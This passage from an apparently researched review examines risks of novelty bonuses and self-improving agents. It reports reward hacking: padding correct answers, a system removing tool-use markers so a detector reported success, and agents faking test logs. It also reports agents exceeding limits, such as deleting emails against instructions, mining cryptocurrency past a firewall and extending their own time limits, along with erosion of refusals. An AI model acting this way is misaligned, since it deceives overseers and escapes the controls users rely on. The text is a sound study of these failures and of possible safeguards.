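| Surprise to a frozen model | OLMo3-7B | 2.8% → 3.2% | 29% → 36% (32 attempts, OlymMATH-Hard) |

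The reported results all improve with the bonus, and the gains are mostly larger when the models get many attempts, as one would expect if the bonus preserves variety. But some of the gains were measured on very few problems. AIME, an American mathematics contest, has 30 problems a year, so DIVER's gain of 6.7 points amounts to two problems. The models are also small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

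Rewarding variety can also make a model worse at some tasks. At the point in training when the model with the frozen-reference bonus was best at mathematics, it solved 46% of the Bridges puzzles, one of the four kinds it had trained on. The model without the bonus solved 79.5%. On another kind of puzzle, the model with the bonus did better, solving 66.7% compared with 53.5%.

### When novelty outweighs correctness

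An invented example shows how a novelty bonus can go wrong. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the bonus is 1.5 times the answer's novelty, which is scored from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Novelty | Reward if every answer can earn the bonus | Reward if only correct answers can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method, correct | 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| New method, correct | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| New and wrong | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0 |
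| Familiar method, correct, then padded with nonsense | 0.9 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

If every answer can earn the bonus, a novel wrong answer scores higher (1.35) than a familiar correct one (1.15). On a hard problem, a novel answer is also much easier to produce than a correct one, so the model will earn the bonus far more often than the ordinary reward.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues used DIVER to test whether models game a diversity bonus. When they gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the answers became extremely long and accuracy fell severely. Long, rambling answers share little text, so they score well on diversity. A length penalty kept the answers short but did not restore accuracy, whereas giving the bonus only to correct answers did.

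DIVER's bonus can change which policy is best, although the paper includes a proof that it cannot. The proof treats the bonus as a series of small rewards, one for each token, equal to the change in diversity at that token. Such proofs normally rely on the small rewards cancelling out over a whole episode, but DIVER's add up to the diversity of the finished answer. A large enough bonus can therefore still make a novel wrong answer the better choice. In practice, the cap, the falling weight and the rule about correct answers provide the protection against this.

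That rule removes the reward for novel wrong answers, but a large bonus can still lower accuracy. Hu, Jia and colleagues varied the weight of ExTra's bonus, which only correct answers could earn. With a weight of 1, a model trained with the full ExTra method solved 52.0% of problems in one attempt. With a weight of 5, it solved 41.6%, below the 47.1% reached with plain GRPO, which has no bonus. They don't describe what the model wrote at the higher weight, so it is unclear whether the drop came from gaming or just poor training.

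### Correct answers with padding

The last row of the example is harder to deal with, because the padded answer is correct. It earns 2.35, more than a correct answer that uses a new method.

Chen and colleagues saw a model do this. Their method, DQO, scores a whole group of answers at once. It builds a table L of the similarities between every pair of answers and takes its determinant, a number that is large when the answers differ in many directions and zero when any two have the same embedding. For two answers with similarity s, it is 1 − s². The training objective in outline is

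total = sum of the answers' rewards + α × log(determinant of L + I)

where I is a fixed table of ones and zeros that keeps the logarithm from becoming hugely negative. This measure is itself a defence against a cheap kind of variety. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the average distance between answers in the city experiment, the model gave New Orleans or Asheville 85% of the time, since two distant clusters are enough for a high average. With the determinant, it recommended 11 cities.

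They then trained a small model on grade-school mathematics problems, using a program that checked only the final answer. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver coins, and the model had to find the total. It correctly answered 110, then started on an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The answer to Gretchen's problem had already earned the reward for correctness, and the unrelated question made the response look different from the others.

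Chen and colleagues tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity score by the similarity between the problem and the response, so that irrelevant text would score lower. The model still got around the check. On a problem about how long Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, it gave the correct answer of 5 hours and then made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog, which looked relevant because it mentioned Bobby and involved minutes.

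Replacing the answer checker with a reward model, a network trained to judge the quality of a whole response, did stop the padding, because padding now lowered the score. With DQO, the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 87.9% to 91.2%, and the share solved in one attempt barely changed. But a reward model takes more computation to run and can make mistakes that a simple checker doesn't. A strong diversity bonus can also outweigh its score. When Chen and colleagues gave diversity more weight on a test of following instructions, variety rose sharply and the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

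A developer could also cut off everything after the first final answer before measuring novelty, but the model could then put the padding before the answer, where it is harder to separate from real reasoning. In DIVER, for example, an answer with four common formulas has an equation diversity of zero. If the model also works through an unrelated problem with twelve formulas of its own, the score rises to 12/16, or 0.75. The frozen-reference bonus could be gamed in a similar way, since 100 unusual tokens scattered through a 25,000-token answer would raise the score.

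Neither paper reports padding of this kind. A language model that ranked answers by qualities including relevance and efficiency put DIVER's first 76.4% of the time, which suggests that they contained little nonsense. This check matters because accuracy, the main measure in all these papers, can't detect padding, and an answer checker marks the padded answer about Gretchen's coins as correct.

### How much protection a cap gives

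Limiting the size of the bonus is the most common safeguard, but with GRPO it gives less protection than it appears to. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by dividing its lead over the group average by the spread of the group's scores. If one of four correct answers is padded and scores 1.2 more than the other three, its advantage is 1.73. If a cap reduces that gap to 0.05, the spread shrinks in proportion and the advantage is still 1.73.

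On easy problems where every answer is correct, and on hard ones where every answer is wrong, even a tiny bonus can decide which answers training strengthens. CDE's cap keeps the reward for a surprising wrong answer negative, but GRPO will still strengthen that answer if it scores higher than the other wrong ones. The cap works as intended when a group contains both correct and wrong answers, because the difference between right and wrong then accounts for most of the spread in rewards. ExTra avoids the problem by adding its bonus after the division by that spread.

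Some newer methods make the reward for diversity depend on quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that a model rewarded only for diversity can raise its reward by producing irrelevant, malformed or needlessly wordy text. Its method rewards diversity only when a reward model scores the response above a threshold for that prompt, and adds explicit penalties for known ways of gaming the reward. *MindGPT-4ov* (2025) multiplies the quality reward by the diversity score, so a worthless response gets no reward however unusual it is, and also penalises excess length.

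Safeguards like these matter most for tasks that have no checkable answer, such as writing an essay or choosing a research question, which are also tasks people want open-ended systems to do. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains models on such tasks by comparing their responses in pairs. It offers two optional bonuses, one for novelty and one for usefulness, the latter inspired by Schmidhuber's theory of compression. Each has a weight of only 0.1. Without a checker, training can't reward only correct answers, so the protection depends on how good the judge is.

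Models also game rewards that have nothing to do with novelty. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks. On a set of harder problems, the worst model cheated in 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Padding comes from the same weakness, a checker that examines only part of the work. But ordinary training doesn't reward a model for adding text after a correct answer, while the novelty bonus does.

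Small models have gamed novelty bonuses, in one case even after researchers added a check meant to stop it. But moderate bonuses combined with a good check on quality have made models better at solving problems, with no reported gaming. A more capable model might find tricks that a judge can't detect, but these experiments don't test that.

### Agents that use tools

Irrelevant text after a correct answer only wastes computing time, but an agent would pad its work with actions. If a company trained an office agent with a bonus for novel behaviour, given only when it completed its task, the agent could write the requested report and then open unrelated files, run unfamiliar commands or email people it had never contacted. Under the rule about correct answers, all of this would earn the bonus because the report was fine, and any damage would be an exploration accident.

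No published experiment seems to have tested this with tools that could do lasting damage. A few experiments have rewarded tool-using agents for exploring, but only in simulations or with tools for looking up information.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching a fixed set of paragraphs. In one version, the agent earned an extra reward of 0.1 when it retrieved a combination of paragraphs new to the current batch of training examples. The paper's main comparison leaves this version out, so it can't show whether the bonus helped. The agent could have earned the bonus with a pointless search, though this would not have changed anything in the fixed collection.

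The same experiment gives reason to doubt that agents always need a novelty bonus. On questions that required one search to build on another, the agent trained with plain reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the original model and 73 for a model trained to imitate expert searches. The differences are small, but they show no sign that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of questions the agent could solve. An agent that can search several times may explore enough without a novelty bonus.

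*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for consulting a textbook while it solves problems. The bonus requires at least one successful use of the textbook and a correct final solution, and it shrinks during training. A model could earn the bonus by opening the textbook for no reason. To discourage this, the method also assesses each round of reading and gives less credit to unproductive rounds. The bonus rewards tool use rather than novelty, but it can also be gamed through actions that only look like exploration.

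The closest test of a novelty reward in an agent that acts penalises repetition instead of rewarding novelty. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do simulated household chores and to shop in a simulated online store. They were concerned that a strong novelty reward would lead agents into varied but irrelevant behaviour, so they deducted a small amount of reward whenever an agent got an observation it had already had in that episode, and gave no bonus for new ones. These agents succeeded more often than agents trained with other recent methods, and made fewer invalid and repeated actions.

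A penalty of this kind is equivalent to giving a bonus for every new observation and subtracting the same amount at every step. With the bonus alone, an agent could keep raising its total reward by wandering through new places after it had finished its task. With the penalty, wandering can't raise the total. The agent also can't avoid the penalty by writing strange text, because the environment produces the observations. It has to reach a situation that looks different.

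In a simulated house with a limited number of cupboards, avoiding the penalty mostly means working on the task. On the open internet, an agent could avoid it indefinitely without making any progress, because there is always another unfamiliar page to find. On a real computer, an action that breaks something also produces a new observation, so it avoids the penalty just as a useful discovery would.

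## Does safety hold as agents change themselves and keep what they find?

In a simulated house, the effects of a bad action end with the episode, but an agent that keeps notes, tools or changes to its own code can carry a mistake into all its later work, as one island agent did after recording that jumping was useless for climbing. People who worry about open-ended agents expect such changes to weaken the safeguards developers put in place at the start. There is good evidence that this can happen, but much less that novelty seeking is the cause, because most of the agents that lost safeguards were only trying to get better at set tasks.

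### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves by rewriting its own program. Schmidhuber had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for most real changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change, then tests whether it helped.

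The system starts with one agent, a Claude model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of offspring it already has.
2. The parent reads the records of its own tests and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its code, which produces a new agent.
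4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

If two agents have the same score but one has twice as many offspring, the one with more offspring is roughly half as likely to be selected as a parent. This works somewhat like a visit count, because it sends the search to neglected branches. But it doesn't reward agents for new behavior, and a high score still improves an agent's chance of selection. The Claude model's weights never change.

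After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in open-source software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had learned to edit particular lines instead of replacing whole files, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

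To test whether the archive helped, Zhang and colleagues ran a version that always modified the latest working agent. It did worse on both tests because one poor change held back everything that followed. They also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and its progress soon levelled off. Both comparisons measured programming ability, so they can't show whether keeping a varied archive makes agents more or less safe.

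The agents ran in isolated sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access. People monitored the changes, and the archive recorded each agent's parent. The researchers found no evidence of malicious behaviour, but they warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

When it announced the work, Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, described a smaller experiment that gave some reason for this worry. The researchers tried to use the system to reduce hallucination, in which a model makes things up. Some agents had claimed to run software tests that they never ran, and had written fake logs. To catch this, the researchers used markers that showed when an agent had used a tool. Some later agents found real improvements, but in other cases the system removed the markers, against explicit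 instructions, and the detector then reported success.

This is ordinary reward hacking. The system could change the code that produced the evidence for its score, and a search that didn't reward variety would have favoured the same trick. The archive affects what happens afterwards, because a cheating agent with a high score is likely to become a parent and pass the trick on. But the archive also keeps the agents from before the trick, so people can go back to one of them.

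### Agents that change how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, human-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that rewrites both parts.

They tested hyperagents on jobs other than programming. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In another, it writes a reward function for training a four-legged robot in simulation. The table gives the median test scores over five runs.

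| Version | Predicting paper decisions | Designing robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Improvement procedure fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The zero scores make the differences look larger than they are. The starting agent scored zero on papers because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the full system's gain came from learning the format.

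What the agents learned about improving themselves also carried over to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. When the researchers transferred only the part that makes improvements, the best agent it produced in 50 rounds gained 0.620, compared with a gain of 0.100 when they transferred only the part that does tasks. Harmful behavior in the improving part could presumably spread the same way, though the experiment didn't test for this.

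The hyperagents had invented a performance tracker and a memory for lessons from earlier versions. One stored note recorded that a version had begun accepting 94% of papers, and included a target of rejecting 55% to 65%. Such a target can raise the score if it matches the proportion of rejected papers in the data, but it doesn't help the agents judge a particular paper, and later versions inherit this shortcut as advice.

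In the main experiments, people controlled how the system selected and tested agents, and the agents never saw the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding those tasks does not stop an agent from gaming the scores it gets during the search. They have also begun experiments in which agents change the selection procedure.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to optimisation algorithms, which search for the best solution to a problem. One agent rewrites its own instructions and those of a second agent, which then edits the algorithm. The editable project files include the evaluation code, so an agent could raise its score by changing the test, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did by removing the markers.

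Early self-modifying programs also had trouble judging their own changes. Ren and colleagues write that EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. Today's systems use automatic tests for most of that work, so they can make many more changes than a person could review, but they catch only the faults the tests cover.

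### How self-improvement weakened safeguards

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured such faults directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results, and they looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). The table gives one result for each part, with the effect of the remedy they tried.

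| What the agent changes | Measure (higher is safer) | Before | After | After, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Absolute-Zero, 7B) | Safe responses | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools (Qwen3-235B) | Software with hidden malicious code refused | not applicable | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

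In Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between inventing programming tasks it can learn from and solving them, much like the automatic curricula of open-ended agents. Shao and colleagues trained two models this way for 200 steps and tested their safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, although the self-made tasks contained nothing openly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards recovered only part of the loss. These models started from base and coding versions of Qwen2.5. Base models have had little safety training, so they are a weak test of whether such training lasts. But two other self-training methods also made models less safe, including one that started from a large Llama model with ordinary safety training. An agent that had learned to use a computer by practising on its own failures stopped avoiding phishing websites.

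SE-Agent, running on the large Qwen3-Coder model, solved ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had worked. With those strategies in its prompt and no change to the model, it refused far fewer harmful requests, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules restored only a little more than a quarter of the lost refusals.

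In a second memory test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in which an agent's past experience pointed to a bad shortcut. In one, a medical agent had done well by reassuring people and suggesting deep breaths, and it gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Top models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose a harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. The remedy reduced the average rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%.

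Because the researchers planted these misleading experiences, the test measures how easily a bad lesson sways an agent, not how often an agent learns one. A customer service simulation gives some idea of how an agent can learn one. The agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then gave a refund for an unreasonable request and got a high rating. By round 60 it had concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed. Monitoring for gradual decline would have given almost no warning.

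The tests of tools are relevant to Voyager's skill library, which stored a faulty program for making planks because the program had worked once. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks. The first was harmless, such as unpacking a bundle of files, and the agent could write and save a tool for it. The second was riskier, such as unpacking a bundle that contained a file path designed to make the tool write outside the chosen folder.

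Across eight models, agents did the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In 34.5% of all cases the saved tool was faulty, and in 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without proper checks. The test shows how a library can spread a fault to new situations. It doesn't show that storing tools made each model worse, because a model can write insecure code without a library. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient.

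Agents were also poor at spotting bad tools made by other people. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models refused only 7.3% of them. A prompt to check for danger was by far the most effective remedy, raising the refusal rate to 69.0%. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers propose automatic security checks before storage and again before reuse, but they did not test this.

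AFlow, the system in the workflow test, searches for a sequence of steps that solves more programming problems. It settled on making three separate attempts and choosing the best. If each attempt independently refuses a harmful request 36.3% of the time, all three will refuse only 4.8% of the time (0.363³). If the system picks an answer that complies whenever it has one, it should therefore refuse about 5% of harmful requests, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Refusals are probably not independent, since some requests are more obviously harmful than others, but the calculation suggests that repetition could account for much of the drop in refusals.

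The Darwin Gödel Machine found nearly the same improvement, which was to make several attempts and have a model choose among them. It may therefore also have become more likely to carry out harmful requests, but its benchmarks measured only programming ability and would not have shown this.

Shao and colleagues' results are strong evidence that an agent can become less safe while getting better at its work. But they are weak evidence against novelty seeking, because most of these systems improved by keeping whatever had worked or earned good ratings, and the refund agent came to rely too heavily on a familiar strategy. Absolute-Zero comes closest to seeking new things to learn, but the researchers didn't compare it with a model trained for equally long on tasks written by people.

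### Safety training that lasted

That missing comparison matters because earlier research found that further training on harmless data can also weaken a chat model's safeguards. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected the same in agents that use tools, but found that most of the effect of safety training persisted.

The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools, so its mistakes do no real damage. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out carelessly. For example, if a user asks the agent to help free disk space, it should work out that it must not delete important files. Another model scores safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

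All 19 open models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, typically because they acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut therefore trained four small models to be safe, then trained them again to be helpful, with no reward for safety. Both rounds used direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain remained:

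persistence = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Suppose a model scores 1.0 after helpfulness training only, 2.0 after safety training only and 1.84 after both. Persistence is then (1.84 − 1.0) / (2.0 − 1.0), or 84%, the figure Plaut found.

Plaut's experiment is good evidence that later training does not necessarily destroy safe habits, but it is a much less demanding test than continual self-improvement. The models were trained for only one more round, on a fixed set of examples, using a method that discourages them from moving far from the safety-trained version. If every round of self-improvement kept 84% of the remaining gain, about 17% would be left after ten rounds. Losses may not build up this way, and the experiment does not test whether they do.

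The two studies also differ in that Shao and colleagues mostly measured whether agents refuse harmful requests, while Plaut mostly measured whether agents handle legitimate requests with care. An agent could stop doing one and still do the other, and Plaut presents the result as adding to earlier findings, not contradicting them.

Across all the training methods, the safer a model was, the less helpful it tended to be (R² = 0.77), and even training on both at once did not produce models that did well on both. Yet the training examples included a simple strategy that usually achieved both, which was to use the tools to gather information and then offer the user clear options without acting. These agents would have been safer if they had been more curious, in the sense of finding out more before acting. A reward for novelty wouldn't necessarily teach this, because an agent can also see something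 new by deleting files.

### The deleted inbox

The best-known case of an agent losing a safeguard outside the laboratory is the OpenClaw inbox deletion. Sheth and colleagues cite it as an early sign of the risks of open-endedness. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, messages and files. The user in this case was Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta.

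According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had tested the agent for weeks on an unimportant inbox, where it did well. She then connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Fortune (2026) quotes her post about watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that the agent tried to delete her emails, so accounts differ on how much it deleted.

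Yue also blamed the shortened record, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. If that is right, the agent was doing a routine chore without the instruction to wait, not experimenting or looking for anything new.

The incident supports Sheth and colleagues' argument against relying on a single safety check, since weeks of good behaviour on a test inbox did not predict what happened on a larger one. But the agent had not evolved between the two. The larger inbox made the conversation long enough to need shortening, and the same thing could happen to an agent that never changes itself.

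### The edited instruction file

The other OpenClaw report is more relevant to this dispute, but the evidence for it is weaker. Sheth and colleagues write that an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to SOUL.md, a file that shapes its behaviour, and that nobody noticed the change for two weeks. They cite only a post from a company called CrewClaw, so the account is second-hand, and they don't describe any damage.

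OpenClaw's design makes the story plausible. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent can edit the text files that shape its behaviour, and that the software puts SOUL.md into the prompt before the agent starts thinking. A line the agent adds on Monday can therefore influence everything it does on Tuesday. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* confirms that scheduled jobs keep running after the conversation that created them ends.

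Agents can also make such edits in normal use. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user found that the agent had added a "Strategic decision filter" to its file about them, which they had never dictated but thought fitted well. The security scan on ClawHub's *Openclaw Soul* page warns that this add-on may let an agent keep changing its memories and behaviour without the user reviewing every change.

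If the SOUL.md story is accurate, the harm happened because the agent was allowed to rewrite its own instructions and nobody checked them. The edits could have come from novelty seeking or from an attempt to be more useful, and we can't tell which from the report. Whatever the motive, a saved instruction takes effect again in every later session, whereas the agent that deleted Yue's emails did its damage in one session.

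### Accidents with no reward for novelty

Agents have also done unexpected things when nobody rewarded them for novelty and they had no lasting changes to build on. The software engineer Chris Boyd used OpenClaw to send himself a daily news summary, then gave it access to his text messages. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that the agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife and messaged random contacts. Boyd blamed badly made software. Whatever went wrong affected other people because the agent now had permission to send messages.

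A more serious example comes from Alibaba, where researchers were training a coding agent called ROME. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how the company's firewall raised alarms about activity on the training servers. The agent had opened a connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside computer in a way that could bypass the firewall, and had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks. The researchers called this behaviour a side effect of letting the agent use tools freely during reinforcement learning.

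ROME's training rewarded success at tasks, not novelty. Exploration may still have played a part, because all reinforcement learning involves trying varied actions, and the agent could have found mining by chance. It is unclear how mining would have helped it complete its tasks. ROME shows that an agent can behave in surprising and costly ways without a novelty bonus, so an unexpected action is not in itself a sign of curiosity.

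The clearest case in this literature of an agent causing a loss in order to learn something is still the island agent that threw its ring into the sea to see how far it would fly. Researchers have mostly tested novelty-seeking agents in simulations, while companies and individuals have given real access mainly to agents that do chores. The lack of serious exploration accidents may therefore reflect where people have used these agents more than how safe they are.

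### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out whether novelty seeking makes lasting changes more dangerous, researchers would need to vary the two separately. They could give all agents the same model, tools, permissions and tasks, and use realistic copies of inboxes and servers that record damage. Half the agents would earn a bonus for novelty. Within each half, some would keep the notes, tools and code changes they make, while the others would lose them after every task. The table shows one possible result, with invented numbers for the share of tasks in which an agent does harm.

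| Reward | Agent starts afresh each time | Agent keeps what it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 2% | 5% |
| Task success and novelty | 3% | 12% |

In this example, keeping discoveries adds 3 percentage points of harm without the novelty bonus and 9 points with it. The extra 6 points would be evidence that novelty seeking makes lasting changes more dangerous. If keeping discoveries added 3 points in both rows, persistence would still be a valid worry, but equally so for agents that only do chores.

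Novelty-seeking agents would probably take more actions, so researchers should also compare harm per action. Otherwise, an agent could look more dangerous merely because it does more. Researchers could also give the notes and tools saved by novelty-seeking agents to new agents with no novelty bonus. If the new agents did just as much harm, the danger would come from the saved notes and tools, and switching off the bonus would not remove it.

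Safety is hard to measure mainly because serious accidents are rare. Researchers would need about 2,300 independent trials in each of the two groups they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harm from 1% to 2% of tasks. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes about two weeks. Researchers could test a finished agent thousands of times, but this can't replace separate runs because agents from the same run share ancestors.

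A cheaper first step would be to repeat existing experiments and give the resulting agents the safety tests that Shao and colleagues used. Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents both report runs with and without an archive, and their code is public. Repeating both kinds of run would test the effect of keeping many varied agents, not of rewarding novelty, but it would be the first direct comparison of how well safeguards last in an open-ended search and in one that follows a single line of agents.

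## Can novelty seeking be limited without stopping discovery?

It is best to stop a dangerous experiment before the agent runs it, because an agent that keeps its discoveries can also keep its mistakes. This is hard to do without also stopping experiments that lead to discoveries. Optimists expect a language model's knowledge of danger to help. People who worry about open-ended agents point out that a reward for novelty sends an agent into the situations whose dangers the model knows least about.

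### Which remedies from 2016 carry over

Amodei and colleagues listed six remedies for dangerous exploration, using mostly robots and aircraft as examples. Some of these remedies are better suited than others to agents that write code and use the web.

Risk-sensitive goals make rare disasters count for more. Suppose one action usually earns 10 points but has a 1% chance of losing 500, while another always earns 4. The first earns 4.9 on average, so an ordinary agent prefers it, but an agent that judges actions by their worst outcome chooses the second. The method works for any agent that knows the odds, but nobody knows them for a command the agent has never run.

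Demonstrations show the agent how an expert behaves, so it has less to find out for itself. Language models have already learned from a vast number of demonstrations in human writing and code. Designers can also limit how far an agent departs from expert behavior, but a novelty bonus rewards such departures.

Simulation works well for code, because an agent can work on a copy of a project inside a disposable machine. The web is poorly suited to simulation because nobody can realistically simulate everyone who might read an agent's emails or rely on a page it changes.

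Bounded exploration lets the agent act freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited harm. For example, a quadcopter can explore high above the ground, where it has time to recover from any mistake. The nearest equivalent for a software agent is a set of permissions, such as which folders it can change and how much it can spend. These are harder to get right than a minimum height, because permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. For instance, an agent that can read private files and send messages can leak the files.

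The agent may also be able to change the limits placed on it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems, describes how the AI Scientist, which had permission to edit its experiment code, ran into a two-hour limit on its experiments and changed it to four hours. In another case, it added a line that made the program relaunch itself over and over. A limit only constrains an agent if it is enforced somewhere the agent can't edit, such as the operating system or a separate machine.

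Trusted-policy oversight permits any action that a reliable controller could recover from. A quadcopter, for example, may dive as long as the controller can pull it out in time. Backups make many coding actions recoverable, since an agent can safely rewrite files that a tested program can restore, but they can't reverse actions such as sending an email.

The last remedy is for the agent to ask a person before it acts. Amodei and colleagues expected agents to take too many exploratory actions, too quickly, for people to check them all. Sheth and colleagues mention that FunSearch, a system in which a language model evolves programs, needed about a million iterations to find one useful result. At a minute each, a person would need more than eight working years to check them all. The agent therefore has to judge which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while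 it waits for an answer.

Simulation, permissions and backups give good protection where the developer controls the whole environment. They give less protection on the open web, where the developer controls only the agent's side.

### Safe neighbourhoods, budgets and rules

Sheth and colleagues propose further limits for open-ended systems, as directions for research and not as finished solutions. One is to keep exploration close to behaviour that people already know to be safe. In its simplest form, the system may try a new behaviour x only if

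distance from x to the nearest known safe behaviour ≤ ε

where ε sets how far it can go. Everything depends on how the system measures distance. A command that deletes the folder "build-old" differs by four characters from one that deletes "build", yet the first might clear out rubbish and the second might destroy a month's work. A simulated chemistry experiment, on the other hand, can look unlike anything before it and harm nobody. Sheth and colleagues recognise that the measure must track closeness to danger as well as difference from the past. They suggest that language models could estimate both where no formula exists.

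Another proposal is a budget for novelty or complexity, which limits how much each new product can differ from the last. If a system can move 0.1 units per round, it can still be 5 units from its starting point after 50 rounds, so a budget limits how fast the system moves but doesn't control where it ends up. This still helps people who monitor the system continuously, because each step is small enough to follow. It doesn't help someone who inspected the system only once at the start, and it rules out discoveries that require one large step.

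They also suggest rules that the system must never break, whatever else changes. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) measured how often two small models completed harmless tasks with and without a compact set of safety rules, in four areas such as email and travel. The rules lowered success by exactly 4 percentage points in all eight comparisons. GPT-4o mini, for example, fell from 92% to 88% on email. Every figure is a multiple of four, so each test may have had only 25 tasks, in which case the models completed one fewer task per test with the rules. The loss was small, but these were routine tasks, and an agent looking for unusual methods would probably run into the rules more often.

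Rules can also refer only to things that the people writing them could name. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) considers future systems that would invent new concepts and extend their own standards of evaluation. It argues that the mechanism that would make such a system open-ended would also make it hard to constrain, and it calls designing suitable constraints an open problem.

### Discovery without forbidden attempts

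Ecoffet and colleagues proposed selective discovery, a direct test of whether limits and discovery can coexist. In the simple version, a novelty search must find as many new behaviors as it can without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. A harder version uses a grid of niches, like the grid of attacks in Rainbow Teaming. The designer marks some niches as desirable and others as forbidden, and the search must fill the desirable niches with good solutions without ever discovering a good solution for a forbidden one.

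The word "ever" makes the test demanding. Ordinary novelty search can discard a behaviour after it causes a crash, but by then the robot is broken. To pass, the search has to predict which untried behaviours would cause a crash. Ecoffet and colleagues also asked how much of a burden this would add for a given level of confidence.

No published study seems to have run the test in full, but some have come close. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a real four-legged robot teach itself varied ways of walking from five hours of practice. They defined safe states by hand as those in which the robot stays upright. Training kept the expected penalty for unsafe states below a limit, and the system stored a behaviour only if it came from a safe state. In simulation, the resulting skills covered a range of joint positions four times as wide as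 those of the competing methods. The variety was also useful when the researchers disabled some of the real robot's joints or legs, and the method did better than the alternatives in three of five cases. However, the robot could still fall over while it was learning, so the method keeps unsafe behaviours out of the collection but doesn't prevent the robot from trying them.

*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) replaced the hand-drawn boundary with people's preferences and tested the method in simulated rooms containing hazards. In most of them, the method found varied skills that fitted those preferences. But a negative value for one setting in the objective could produce skills contrary to human values, so whoever controls that setting can direct the search toward or against those values.

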